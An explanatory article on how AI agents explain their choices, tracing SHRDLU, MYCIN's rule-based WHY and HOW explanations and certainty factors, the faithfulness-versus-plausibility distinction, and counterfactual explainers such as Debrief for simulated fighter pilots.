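# How artificial agents explain their choices in plain language, and what those explanations leave out

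## What does it mean for an artificial agent to explain a choice?

An artificial agent is a program, or a machine controlled by one, that takes in its situation and acts on it, usually repeatedly. Chess programs and language models that book train tickets are both examples. People who work with agents want to know why the agents act as they do, and since about 1970 programmers have tried to build agents that can answer that question in ordinary English. Most of this work is now called explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI. One of the earliest attempts was SHRDLU, a program by Terry Winograd at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which moved toy blocks around a simulated table and answered typed questions about what it had done.

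### SHRDLU's chain of reasons

*Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) reproduces a long dialogue between a person and a program that controls a simulated arm. The person asks for a stack made of both red blocks and either a green cube or a pyramid. The arm puts a green cube on the large red block, takes a small green pyramid off the little red cube, and sets the red cube on top of the stack. A few requests later, the person asks about the moment when the arm picked up that pyramid, and then keeps asking why.

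The program had picked up the pyramid "to get rid of it", and had done that "to clean off the red cube". It cleaned off the cube to put it on a large green cube, and it did that to stack up the three blocks. When the person asked "why did you do that?" once more, the program printed its final reason, "because you asked me to".

To carry out a command, SHRDLU split the goal into subgoals, and split those again until it came down to movements of the hand. The questions climbed one branch of that tree:

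- Stack up the three blocks (the person's request)
  - Put the red cube on the green cube
    - Clear the top of the red cube
      - Get rid of the green pyramid
        - Pick up the green pyramid

SHRDLU answered each "why" question with a simple lookup one step up its tree of remembered goals. When it finished a goal of a kind worth remembering, it stored an event with a start time, an end time and a "reason", which was the name of the nearest remembered event above it in the tree. If the goal came straight from the person's typing, the reason was a special symbol, which the program turned into "because you asked me to". SHRDLU answered "how" questions by listing the subgoals below. At the lowest level there were no subgoals to list, so the program printed that it could not analyse how.

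Winograd's *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* credits its system with "some understanding of its own motives" in a comment beside the dialogue. That is generous, since the system essentially looks up a recorded goal. Still, its explanations are true, unlike those of many later systems. The recorded goal is the one that called the action, and without it the arm would not have touched the pyramid.

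Repeatedly asking why leads only from an action to the higher goals it served, but many of the program's choices were between different ways of meeting the same goal. The person had allowed a green cube or a pyramid, and the program took a cube. It chose the green cube that had nothing on it. To get rid of an object, its procedure was to try the table first and then anything else that would hold it. Asking why doesn't reveal any of this, and Winograd notes that the program could not examine the details of its own procedures.

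An agent's policy is whatever maps its situation to its action. SHRDLU's policy was a set of hand-written procedures, while a recent agent's may be a neural network. A heuristic rule is an if-then rule of thumb that usually works but is not guaranteed to, such as "If something is in the way, try the table first." A person may write such a rule, or a program may learn it.

### Cause, justification and purpose

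*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to tell AI researchers what an explanation is. He relies on the philosopher David Lewis, who held that explaining an event means giving someone information about its causal history.

The word "why" is ambiguous. Miller borrows an example from Daniel Dennett, who asks why planets are spherical and why ball bearings are spherical. Planets are round because of physics and not for any purpose, while ball bearings are round because a designer wanted them round. Dennett calls the first sense of "why" "how come?" and the second "what for?".

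Explaining an artificial agent's choice can also mean justifying the rule that produced it, because someone can accept that the agent followed a rule and still want to know whether the rule is any good. Miller's imaginary dialogue illustrates these different senses. A person asks a program that labels pictures of insects and spiders why it labelled one picture as a spider instead of a beetle. The program answers that the animal has eight legs, which is the cause of the choice because it triggered the rule. The person then asks how the program knows that spiders have eight legs. It answers that nearly every eight-legged animal in its training examples carried the label "spider", which justifies the rule. Finally, the person asks why the animal isn't an octopus, and the program answers that its function is only to classify arthropods, which is an explanation of purpose.

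In SHRDLU, cause and purpose coincide because stored goals called the actions. They are separate in an agent that reacts by rule and stores no goals. Its actions have causes, but the purpose exists only in the mind of whoever wrote the rule. SHRDLU also could not justify its choices. Winograd's procedure presumably tried the table first because a table usually has room, but the program's answers to "why" questions could not include that reason. MYCIN, a medical program with higher stakes, had the same gap a few years later.

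### Faithful reasons and plausible reasons

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that people tend to run together. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning that actually led to the output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Suppose a delivery robot has one rule for a certain junction, which is to turn left on odd-numbered dates and right on even ones. On 7 May it turns left, and it could report either of these:

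- "I turned left because the right-hand corridor was crowded."
- "I turned left because today is the 7th."

The corridor answer is plausible but has nothing to do with why the robot turned left. The date answer is perfectly faithful, though most people who heard it would suspect a fault. A counterfactual test can distinguish the two by changing one part of the situation and checking whether the choice changes. The robot still turns left when the corridor is empty, but it turns right when its calendar is moved forward a day. Adding a justification to the date answer, such as that alternating routes spreads the wear on the floor, would make it sound much better but no more faithful, because the robot keeps no record of wear.

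People cannot tell whether a plausible explanation is also faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if they could, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. People's ratings of explanations therefore measure only plausibility. Checking whether explanations help people do better work doesn't test faithfulness either. Suppose a system highlights words in a text to show what mattered to a model, but it highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would learn to trust predictions that came with highlighted words, and their performance would improve, even though the highlights had no connection with how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who reads a prediction about reoffending alongside a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes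 that explanation for the model's reasoning.

A stated reason can be compared against hand-written rules, but neural networks have no such readable mechanism. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that researchers test faithfulness in language models through indirect proxies, each with its own assumptions, and that the results can differ between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that a strictly faithful explanation is possible, since an explanation approximates the reasoning and so loses information. They want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead, for a given task or kind of input. Their argument also applies to rule-based agents, but the problem is less serious there. SHRDLU dropped individual hand movements from its memory, which made its answers incomplete but not wrong.

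Miller allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation could sometimes be the better choice if the goal is to win a person's trust. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, because an explanation can convince people whether or not the model was correct. Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, goes further and refuses to count after-the-fact rationalisations, human-sounding reasons produced without access to what caused the choice, as explanations. Langley's rule seems right for anyone who has to correct an agent's behaviour. If a building manager believes the robot's answer about the corridor and clears it, the robot will still turn left on the next odd date.

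### How people explain what someone did

People readily see purpose in behavior. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed volunteers a film of two triangles and a circle moving, and the volunteers described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, 2025) reports that this habit extends to real machines.

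The fullest account of this kind of explanation in Miller's survey comes from the psychologist Bertram Malle. People first classify behaviour as intentional or unintentional. An act counts as intentional if the person wanted an outcome, believed the act would bring it about, formed an intention on that basis, had the skill to do it, and was aware of doing it. People explain unintentional behaviour, such as tripping, only by its causes. They mostly explain intentional acts by giving reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires the person acted on. Sometimes they cite what Malle calls the causal history of those reasons, such as the person's upbringing or mood. At other times they cite an enabling factor, which explains how the person was able to do the act but not why they attempted it.

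In the green pyramid example, a reason would be that the program had the goal of clearing the red cube. The causal history would be that Winograd wrote the stacking procedure that way, and an enabling factor would be that the hand was free. All of SHRDLU's answers except the last give only desires. It never mentions the matching belief, that there was a pyramid on the cube. According to a study by Kashima and colleagues that Miller cites, people also favour desires over beliefs and leave out a belief that is already clear to the listener. The pyramid's position would have been clear to SHRDLU's listener, who had the scene on a screen.

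Malle's account describes how people talk about action, which may not match what produces it. Miller says explicitly that beliefs and desires may not be the true causes of human behaviour. People's reports on their own decisions are "seldom perfect", in Langley's words, and in experiments people have given mistaken accounts of their own choices. So a machine that talks fluently about what it wanted and believed is explaining itself in the way people do, but its explanation may still be wrong. SHRDLU's wants were stored as data that anyone could inspect. If a system with no stored goals gave the same kind of explanation, it might be a rationalisation.

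Miller concludes from the rest of the literature that explanations are contrastive, selective and social. "Contrastive" is the least obvious of these terms. It means that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else they had expected, and they often leave that alternative unstated. A contrastive question has the form "why this action and not that one?", and the action not taken is the foil. Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door shut. The same answer is useless if the foil is switching on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that just as well.

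The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that a foil makes the explainer's job easier. To explain fully why a picture shows a beetle, the program in Miller's dialogue would have to go through legs, eyes, wings and sting. To explain why it is a beetle and not a spider, the program only has to mention the six legs. But it has to work out which foil the person has in mind. It cannot default to "why this, as opposed to not this?", since Lipton showed that answering that question takes all the causes again. Van Bouwel and Weber dispute that every why-question has a foil. They hold that people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity, and then want the unbroken causal story. But when an agent has just done something unexpected, the person usually does have an alternative in mind. SHRDLU could not handle such questions, even one as simple as "Why that green cube and not the other one?", because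 it stored nothing from which to answer them.

An event has many causes, so people pick one or two as the explanation and expect others to do the same. Miller therefore argues that printing out a system's whole causal chain does not explain its choice. That seems right for most listeners, but whoever selects the causes can mislead them without saying anything false.

Explanations are social because the explainer fits them to what the listener already believes. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) applies this to robots that plan. The robot estimates what the person believes about it, and any plan that would make sense under those beliefs can serve as the foil, the alternative to the robot's own plan. The explanation then supplies the facts that bring the person's beliefs into line with the robot's. SHRDLU barely adapted its explanations to the listener. It used colour and size to identify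 a block no matter who was asking, which Winograd lists among the program's deficiencies.

### What an agent needs in order to explain itself

Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, turned expectations like these into a specification. They had in mind an agent that receives instructions, works alone for a long stretch and then faces questions, such as a military robot in a debriefing. It should be able to do four things:

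1. Explain the decisions it made while planning, including the alternatives it considered, what it expected from each, and why it preferred the one it chose.
2. Report which actions it carried out, in more or less detail as the listener needs, and relate them to its goals, inferences and plans.
3. Explain where events departed from the plan and how it adapted, and on request describe what it would have done in other circumstances.
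4. Put all this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar.

Langley and colleagues argue that to explain its choices, an agent must represent them in a form suited to explanation. It must also keep an episodic memory of what it considered and did, and why, and be able to find the relevant part when asked a question. Early expert systems had mostly replayed their chains of reasoning, and in 2017 the group knew of no system with all four abilities.

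SHRDLU did reasonably well on the second and fourth, at least for blocks. It could go up the tree to explain why it had done something and down the tree to explain how, and anyone could follow the answers. It could not describe alternatives, because its event memory held the goals it had pursued but not the options it had passed over. It also could not explain failure. When asked to stack up two pyramids, it tried, failed and printed "I can't" without giving a reason.

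Langley and colleagues propose judging such agents by asking people to rate how clear and suitable the answers are and how much they trust the agent, and by testing whether people can predict the agent's behaviour after talking to it. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies to the ratings, since a smooth rationalisation would score well on them. A false reason is less likely to pass the prediction test, provided the new situations differ from the old ones in the right way. For example, someone who believed the delivery robot's story about the crowded corridor would expect it to turn right on 9 May if the right-hand corridor was empty, but it would turn left.

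## How does a rule-based program turn its rules into reasons in plain language?

In the 1970s, a group at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on bacterial infections. A doctor answered typed questions about a patient, and MYCIN printed the organisms most likely to be responsible and a recommended treatment. At any question, the doctor could type WHY instead of an answer. MYCIN's medical judgement came from heuristic rules that the group collected from specialists, about 200 in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Most of its explanations were those rules, translated into English and fitted to the patient.

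MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts how Edward Shortliffe, who was writing his dissertation on MYCIN, added a RULE command that displayed the rule the program was considering whenever it asked a question. The rule appeared in the programming language LISP, and at the weekly meetings the group realised that doctors could use the same display if it were in English. Randall Davis then expanded the command into WHY and HOW, and Carlisle Scott and William Clancey extended the program's ability to answer typed questions about a consultation.

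### From goal to rule to question

MYCIN worked backwards from what it had to decide. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* describes how every consultation began with an attempt to apply Rule 092, which recommends a therapy if the patient has an organism that needs treating. To check that condition, the program looked for rules that could settle it and found Rule 090, which covers organisms associated with significant disease. It then had to establish significance. One of the rules for that was Rule 038, under which an organism from a normally sterile part of the body is probably significant. No rule could work out where a culture came from, so MYCIN asked the doctor.

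MYCIN did its backward chaining with two procedures that called each other, MONITOR and FINDOUT. MONITOR checked a rule's conditions in order. When a condition depended on a missing fact, MONITOR called FINDOUT, which either asked the doctor or collected every rule that could establish the fact and passed each one back to MONITOR. For laboratory results, FINDOUT asked the doctor first and tried the rules only if the doctor didn't know. For matters of judgement, such as whether an organism was a contaminant, it tried the rules first.

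Because questions arose in this way, nearly every question came from a rule that MYCIN was using to reach a goal. The exception was a fixed set of basic questions that MYCIN asked as soon as a new culture or organism came up, because physicians were annoyed when those didn't come first. Shortliffe points out that the rules would have required these facts anyway, but MYCIN asked for them at that point because they were on a list a programmer had written.

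### How the rules became English

Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, which revises their *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* (1977), use Rule 009 as their example. It draws on two routine laboratory observations. The gram stain is a dye test that divides most bacteria into gram-positive and gram-negative, and morphology is the shape of the cell, such as a round coccus or a long rod. The rule has two conditions and a conclusion:

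| Part of the rule | In LISP | In English |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 1 | `(SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)` | The gram stain of the organism is gramneg |
| Clause 2 | `(SAME CNTXT MORPH COCCUS)` | The morphology of the organism is coccus |
| Conclusion | `(CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800)` | There is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that the identity of the organism is Neisseria |

`CNTXT` stands for the organism the program is considering, and the function `$AND` joins the two clauses. The number 800 is the rule's strength, 0.8, in thousandths. `TALLY` is the program's confidence that the clauses are true.

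The program assembled the right-hand column for Rule 009 from reusable phrases. Every function, attribute and list that appeared in the rules had a short English phrase with gaps in it. For the attribute PORTAL, the phrase was "the portal of entry of *", and the program replaced the asterisk with the organism. For GRID, a function that looks things up in a table, the phrase was "the (2) associated with (1) is known", and the program filled the numbered gaps with translations of the function's first and second arguments. With a few more phrases like these, it translated a nested LISP expression into a statement that "the list of likely pathogens associated with the portal of entry" was known. Shortliffe admits that the English could be stilted. Attributes with yes-or-no values needed a phrase of their own, because otherwise the program would have printed "the febrile of PATIENT-1 is yes".

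The group built all the rules from a library of about 60 such functions, so a new rule needed no new text if its author used the standard parts. Scott and colleagues contrast this with storing a written description of every rule, which would require someone to write a new description for each rule added. The program also used new rules automatically, because each new rule's name went onto a list attached to the attribute it drew conclusions about, and FINDOUT consulted that list. Rule 037 has different conditions in Shortliffe's account and in the later one by Scott and colleagues, so someone evidently rewrote it, and the English version would have changed with it.

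The regular structure also let the program search its own rules. A template for `CONCLUDE` recorded what each position held: the object, attribute, value, tally and strength. To find every rule that could identify an organism as Neisseria, MYCIN took the list of rules that conclude about identity and kept those with `NEISSERIA` in the value position.

### Climbing and descending the history tree

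The rules show what MYCIN could have done in any consultation. To report what it had done in this one, it kept a history tree, in which each entry was a goal together with the questions asked and the rules tried in pursuit of it. Part of the tree that Scott and colleagues print looks like this:

- Find the identity of ORGANISM-1: asked question 7; Rule 009 failed, Rule 003 succeeded
  - Find its gram stain: asked question 11
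  - Find its category, which Rule 003 needs: Rule 037 succeeded
    - Find whether the infection was hospital-acquired, which Rule 037 needs: asked question 15

Unlike SHRDLU, the program also stored failures, and for each rule that failed, the tree held the number of the clause that stopped it. The published drawing shows Rule 009 failing at clause 1, the gram stain. This looks like a mistake, because the dialogue printed alongside the drawing describes ORGANISM-1 as a gram-negative rod, which would pass clause 1 and fail clause 2.

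The dialogue picks up at question 15, where MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. Since that could mean several things, the program first prints its interpretation, that the doctor wants to know why it is important to find this out. It then answers that the fact will help determine the organism's category. It lists what it has already established for Rule 037, that the organism is gram-negative, a rod, and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). Under that rule, it explains, if the infection was not acquired in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria, and weak evidence that it is a particular species of *Pseudomonas*.

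A second WHY moves one step up the tree. The category matters because Rule 003 uses it to determine the organism's identity. Further WHYs would have led to the goal at the top.

The HOW command traces a statement back to the evidence for it. MYCIN numbers each statement in its answers, so the doctor can type HOW 1.3 to ask how it established that the organism is facultative. It replies that Rule 027 gave evidence of 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. When the doctor types HOW 1.1, about the gram stain, the program prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor answered.

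MYCIN's HOW answers end in data a person supplied, just as SHRDLU's chain of reasons ended in a person's command. MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands also separate the senses of "why" that Dennett distinguished. WHY explains what a question is for, while HOW explains how a belief came about. A doctor would probably use "why" for both in ordinary English.

### Explaining a conclusion that MYCIN did not draw

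Doctors could also type questions in English, during the consultation or after it. MYCIN used a dictionary of about 1,400 words and some 50 patterns to sort each question into a type. Each type had its own routine, which Scott and colleagues call a specialist, for finding the answer.

In one of their examples, a doctor asked why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus for ORGANISM-1. The routine first found every rule that could have concluded streptococcus, then checked the record of the consultation to see what had happened to each. The only such rule was Rule 033. When the doctor asked about it, MYCIN replied that it had never tried the rule because clause 2, which requires a coccus, was already known to be false. The doctor then asked why the organism wasn't a coccus. The program answered that it was definitely a rod, which ruled out every other shape.

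If a program draws conclusions only by rules, the reason it didn't reach a particular conclusion is whatever stopped the rules that could have led to it. The most common obstacle was a false clause, but sometimes no goal had called for the rule, or using it would have been circular. For example, MYCIN skipped Rule 112 because the rule needed the organism's identity to work out its category, and MYCIN was looking for the category in order to find the identity. It offered to print the whole loop, which ran through four rules. If a doctor asked why the organism wasn't *E. coli* when MYCIN had concluded that it was, the program explained how it had reached that conclusion.

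These answers address a foil only if the person names it, and they explain only why it failed. MYCIN often kept several possible identities for an organism. In one printed consultation, it gave *E. coli* a certainty of 0.74 and bacteroides 0.7. None of the question types that Scott and colleagues list lets the doctor ask why one came out ahead of the other, so the doctor had to ask about each in turn and compare the answers.

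A blocking clause can also mislead. MONITOR abandoned a rule at the first false condition, so the record doesn't show whether later conditions would have failed too. A doctor told that streptococcus was ruled out because the organism wasn't a coccus might assume that a coccus would have counted as a streptococcus. But a streptococcus rule that Shortliffe prints has a third condition, that the organism grows in chains. To find out what would have happened, the doctor would have to run a counterfactual test with the shape changed to a coccus.

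The method does not depend on medicine, and the group carried it over to EMYCIN, a version of the program for building expert systems in other fields. According to *Explanation*, a page of notes on EMYCIN, the program answers "why" about a conclusion by reporting the rules for it whose conditions come out above 0.2. It answers "why not" by reporting the first condition in each rule that comes out below 0.2. According to Tong's *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System*, almost all commercial tools for building expert systems offered explanations of this type by 1990.

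### The numbers behind "strongly suggestive"

The 0.2 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and +1 that MYCIN attached to everything it concluded. A value of +1 means that a statement is definitely true, −1 that it is definitely false, and 0 that there is no evidence or that the evidence balances. MYCIN gave each of the doctor's answers a +1 unless the doctor added a whole number from −10 to +10, which the program divided by ten. Shortliffe explains that whole numbers were simpler to type and discouraged people from reading them as probabilities.

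Suppose the laboratory is certain that an organism is gram-negative (1.0) and fairly sure that it is a coccus (0.7). Rule 009 then works as follows:

1. Each clause must have a certainty above 0.2, and both do.
2. The certainty of the clauses together is the lowest of them: min(1.0, 0.7) = 0.7. This is the `TALLY`.
3. The conclusion gets that figure multiplied by the strength of the rule: 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

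If a second rule also supports Neisseria and contributes 0.4, MYCIN combines the two with the formula Z = X + Y(1 − X), where X is the certainty so far and Y is the new contribution. The result is 0.56 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.736. The second rule closes 40% of the gap between 0.56 and certainty. Applying the two rules in the opposite order gives the same total. A mix of evidence for and against a conclusion needs a modified formula.

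The English reduces these numbers to three phrases. Evidence is "strongly suggestive" if the rule's strength is at least 0.8, "suggestive" if it is from 0.4 up to 0.8, and "weakly suggestive" if it is lower. A rule of 0.8 therefore gets the same words as one of 0.95, but different words from one of 0.79. The words also describe how strong the rule is, not how certain the conclusion is. In the example above, rule 009 still reads "strongly suggestive" even though it left Neisseria at 0.56, which would be only "suggestive" on the same scale.

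MYCIN printed the number after the words, so a careful reader could recover what the phrase left out. But the number in brackets wasn't always a certainty factor. In the rule that lists drugs for *Pseudomonas*, the .96 in "colistin (.96)" is the probability that a sample from Stanford's hospital would be sensitive to colistin in the laboratory.

The program's accounts of how several rules added up are harder to read still. When a doctor asked how MYCIN knew that ORGANISM-1 was *E. coli*, it listed three rules with the running total after each, and noted that the doctor had suggested *E. coli* with a certainty of 0.3. If the doctor's answer came first, as its question number implies, the formula can be worked backwards to find what each rule contributed:

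| Source of evidence | Total afterwards | Own contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's answer | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Rule 021 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Rule 084 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Rule 003 | 0.74 | 0.42 |

Rule 003 supplied much stronger evidence than Rule 021, but the printed totals make them look about equally important. Rule 003 raised the total by 0.19 and Rule 021 raised it by 0.17. Rule 003 didn't raise it by more because it came last, when the total had less room left to rise.

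The meaning of the totals is also in some doubt. Shortliffe writes that the positive certainties of mutually exclusive possibilities, such as the possible identities of a single organism, cannot add up to more than 1. But in the consultation that Scott and colleagues print, the certainties for ORGANISM-1's identity add up to about 2.5. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN’s Certainty Factors* shows that the original definition of a certainty factor is inconsistent with the functions MYCIN used to combine them. Heckerman and Shortliffe, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, recommend a method grounded in probability theory instead. An explanation that reports 0.736 is still faithful, because the program calculated and used that number, but a doctor can't read it as a 73.6% chance.

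### Why the explanations match the reasoning

MYCIN's explanations are faithful because the program generated them from the same rules it used to make decisions. The rule interpreter ran the line `(SAME CNTXT MORPH COCCUS)` to make a decision, and the translator turned the same line into English. Running the rules also produced the history tree, so MYCIN did not have to infer afterwards what had happened. If a specialist changed Rule 009, both the program's behaviour and its explanation changed. Anyone who doubted an answer could check the English against the rule, then check the record to see how the rule had been used.

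This property is easy to lose. Tong's JEMAH, a program for writing machine-translation grammars, explained itself from a similar history. It could list the grammar rules applied in translating the English "activate" into the Malay "menggerakkan". But it described those rules with text that people had written in advance and kept in separate files. If someone edited a rule and forgot to update its description, JEMAH would explain the translation by describing the old version of the rule. Each description did include its author and modification date, which would help someone spot the mismatch. JEMAH's history also contained only the rules that had succeeded. Tong classes "Why is the rule PQR not applied?" as a question about the program's control strategy, which is much harder to explain.

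MYCIN's explanations could still mislead, because people wrote the phrase attached to each function, and a phrase could imply more than its function tested. In a MYCIN rule, "known" meant only that the best-supported value had a certainty above 0.2. In the hospital dialogue, the explanation uses "established" for the conclusion that the organism is facultative, which has a certainty of 0.8 and some evidence against it, although a doctor would reasonably take the word to mean greater certainty than that.

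MYCIN's question-answering routines also had to match its interpreter, the code that ran the rules. MYCIN had access to its rules but not to that code, so the programmers built their own understanding of the interpreter into each routine, including when it would skip a rule and what could make one fail. If they had later changed the interpreter without updating the "why not" routine, that routine would have kept giving fluent answers based on how the old interpreter worked.

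MYCIN made some decisions without rules. Early versions chose the preferred drug with a LISP procedure that Shortliffe calls "somewhat arbitrary", so the program could not explain the choice by translating rules. Clancey worked on ways to move that procedure into rules so that the explanation routines could access it. Some calculations for adjusting doses were too mathematical for rules and stayed in special-purpose code, which the team adapted separately to produce explanations.

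MYCIN could also give a true answer to the wrong question, because it identified questions largely by keywords and did not take earlier exchanges into account. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* reports that when the Stanford group later reviewed examples of poor answers, they found simple questions that could mean four or five different things, depending on what the doctor already knew or what had come up before. They also found many cases where the program had picked the right rule but the doctor needed to know why the rule was true. MYCIN could report that it had used Rule 009, for example, but not why a gram-negative coccus is likely to be Neisseria, because the rule did not contain the reason. This gap became central to Clancey's critique of the program.

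## How does an agent explain actions it took over time?

MYCIN could wait as long as the doctor liked between questions, but an agent that flies an aircraft or leads soldiers has to keep acting while its situation changes. By the time someone asks about a decision, the situation that led to it has usually passed. Such an agent also produces a far longer record than MYCIN did. TacAir-Soar, a program that flew simulated fighter aircraft in the 1990s, fired more than 6,000 rules in a typical run.

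Simple robots have the same problem on a smaller scale. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues print seven entries from the trace of a robot that picks up rubble in *The “Why did you do that?” Button*. The seven entries show only that the robot adopted the goal of holding the rubble. A trace like this can be faithful and still useless to the person who asked, so an explainer has to find the few facts that mattered.

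### Replaying a fighter pilot's decision

Debrief, which Johnson describes in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (1994), finds those facts by making TacAir-Soar take the decision again. In Johnson's example, a simulated fighter on patrol picks up an unknown aircraft on its radar. A surveillance plane confirms that the aircraft is hostile, and the fighter closes in and destroys it with a missile. After the mission, the user reads a summary in English, selects a sentence such as "I started using my weapons", and asks for an explanation. Debrief then works through these steps:

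1. It rebuilds the situation at the moment of the decision from changes it recorded during the mission.
2. It runs TacAir-Soar's own rules on that situation, cut off from the battle simulator, and checks that they choose weapons again.
3. It removes one attribute of the situation and reruns the decision. If the agent now does something else, the attribute mattered.
4. If that attribute was an object with properties of its own, such as the enemy aircraft, it removes those properties one at a time as well.
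5. It reports what mattered, along with an action the agent might have taken instead.

Debrief ran seven simulations of altered situations to explain the weapons decision. Two showed that the enemy aircraft mattered, and five showed which of its properties did. For example, it mattered that the agent knew the aircraft was hostile and that the rules of engagement allowed an attack. Debrief also reported that in slightly different circumstances the agent might have flown towards the enemy to close the distance.

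Debrief needed only seven because it doesn't have to simulate every removal. TacAir-Soar runs on Soar, a general architecture for building agents, which stores the result of each simulation as a new rule. That rule includes only the features the result depended on. If Debrief removes some other feature, the stored rule still fires and gives the answer without a new simulation. The stored rules also speed up later explanations of similar decisions.

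The user can also question the agent's reasons. When asked why it believed that the rules of engagement allowed an attack, the agent answered that the aircraft was hostile, that it had identified the aircraft electronically, and that the surveillance plane had confirmed this. Johnson added such questions after US Naval Reserve fighter pilots tried the system and kept wanting to challenge what it told them.

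Debrief's answers leave out which rules fired. Johnson counts this as an advantage, because rule traces contain too much implementation detail. But two agents with quite different rules would get the same explanation if they reacted in the same way to every removal. This hardly matters to a pilot, but a programmer looking for a faulty rule would still need the trace.

Debrief's explanations are faithful in a fairly strong sense, since each one rests on a series of counterfactual tests of the agent's own rules. Their weak point is the recalled situation, which Debrief saves only after the agent has selected an action. By then the action may have changed something, in which case Debrief looks for a mixture of the situations before and after the action in which the agent would make the same choice. Harbers, Broekens and colleagues object in *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*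 that Debrief infers the agent's beliefs and has no access to the actual ones. This is fair for the mixed cases but a little harsh on the others, where Debrief recalls values it recorded during the mission.

### When either reason would have been enough

Removing one thing at a time fails in a case that is easy to construct. Suppose an agent retreats if its fuel is low or its ammunition is low, and at the moment of decision both are low:

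| Situation | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Fuel low, ammunition low | Retreats |
| Fuel removed, ammunition low | Retreats |
| Fuel low, ammunition removed | Retreats |
| Both removed | Fights on |

Neither removal changes the choice, so the method finds that neither shortage mattered, although the agent retreated because of them. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

Nothing in Johnson's description suggests that Debrief deals with it. Johnson defines a critical factor as one without which the decision would have been different, so neither shortage is critical. The only shortcoming Johnson names is that Debrief may miss a reason when that reason is the absence of something. Soar programmers get around that by storing an explicit value such as "unknown".

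The missing reason may exist inside Debrief. The rule that Soar stores after the first simulation should include at least one of the shortages, because the agent's reasoning relied on it. But a program in Soar can't read its own rules, so Debrief can only detect whether a stored rule fires. Soar's designers chose this restriction to reflect how hard people find it to inspect their own memory.

The method would often still work because one condition would arise before the other. If fuel ran low first and the agent turned back at once, Debrief would recall a situation in which only the fuel was low, and removing that condition would change the decision. The method has trouble when both conditions already hold at the moment of choice, perhaps because the agent was in a fight and couldn't break off.

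Removing pairs of attributes would solve this case, but the number of removals to test grows quickly. With 20 attributes there are 20 single removals, 190 pairs and more than a million combinations in all. A test that takes less computation starts from a situation with plenty of fuel and ammunition and makes one of them low at a time. The agent retreats each time, so the explainer can report that either shortage was enough. But this test requires knowing which attributes to try and what their normal values are.

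A rule trace can handle this case. If the agent has one rule for fuel and another for ammunition, the trace shows that both succeeded, and an explainer like MYCIN's would list both. The answer is in the details that Debrief filters out.

### Explaining soldiers by their orders

Another way to shorten an explanation is to record tasks instead of rules. Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, describe Full Spectrum Command, a training game in which the player is a US Army captain with about 120 soldiers. Before a mission, the player gives each platoon a task for each phase. The program then splits the task and the platoon together:

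- Clear the building (a platoon)
  - Secure the perimeter (one squad)
  - Assault the building (the remaining squads)
    - Clear each floor in turn (squads)
      - Clear each room (fire teams)
        - Move into position (individual soldiers)

The tree is much like SHRDLU's, and the program logs each task and unit as it creates them. A mission produces thousands or tens of thousands of log records. Afterwards the trainee can replay the mission, stop it at any point, click on a soldier and choose one of five questions about that soldier's platoon: what its mission is, what the status of that mission is, how the platoon is organised, how many soldiers it has, and how much ammunition is left. The program answers by filling in a sentence template.

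None of the five questions begins with "why", but a trainee can work out some reasons from the answers. If the second squad is standing about, the answer to the status question shows that its assault task is waiting while the first squad's perimeter task is still active. The log, however, holds only the results of each split. A C++ function attached to the task did the splitting, and the explainer couldn't examine it, so it could report which squad took the perimeter but not how the program had chosen that squad. Van Lent and colleagues admit that their soldiers carry out the steps "by rote", and the explainer also couldn't give a reason why the perimeter came first.

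Early versions also answered questions about squads and fire teams. The developers removed those answers, partly to keep the trainee's attention on the platoons and partly because the answers revealed behaviour that didn't match army doctrine. Experts had disagreed about how to interpret the doctrine, and the developers had run short of time. Nobody could see these faults by watching the soldiers move, and the developers left them in. That is understandable for a game that teaches doctrine, but it gives up one of the best uses of an explainer, which is finding faults in the agents.

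*Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Core, Lane and colleagues, 2006) argues for using explanations to find faults in an agent, with the example of a simulated rifleman who never checks the rules of engagement before firing. Someone who can only watch has to wait for a run in which the rifleman fires when the rules forbid it, but someone who can ask why he fired a single shot might find the fault straight away, because his reasons would not include the rules.

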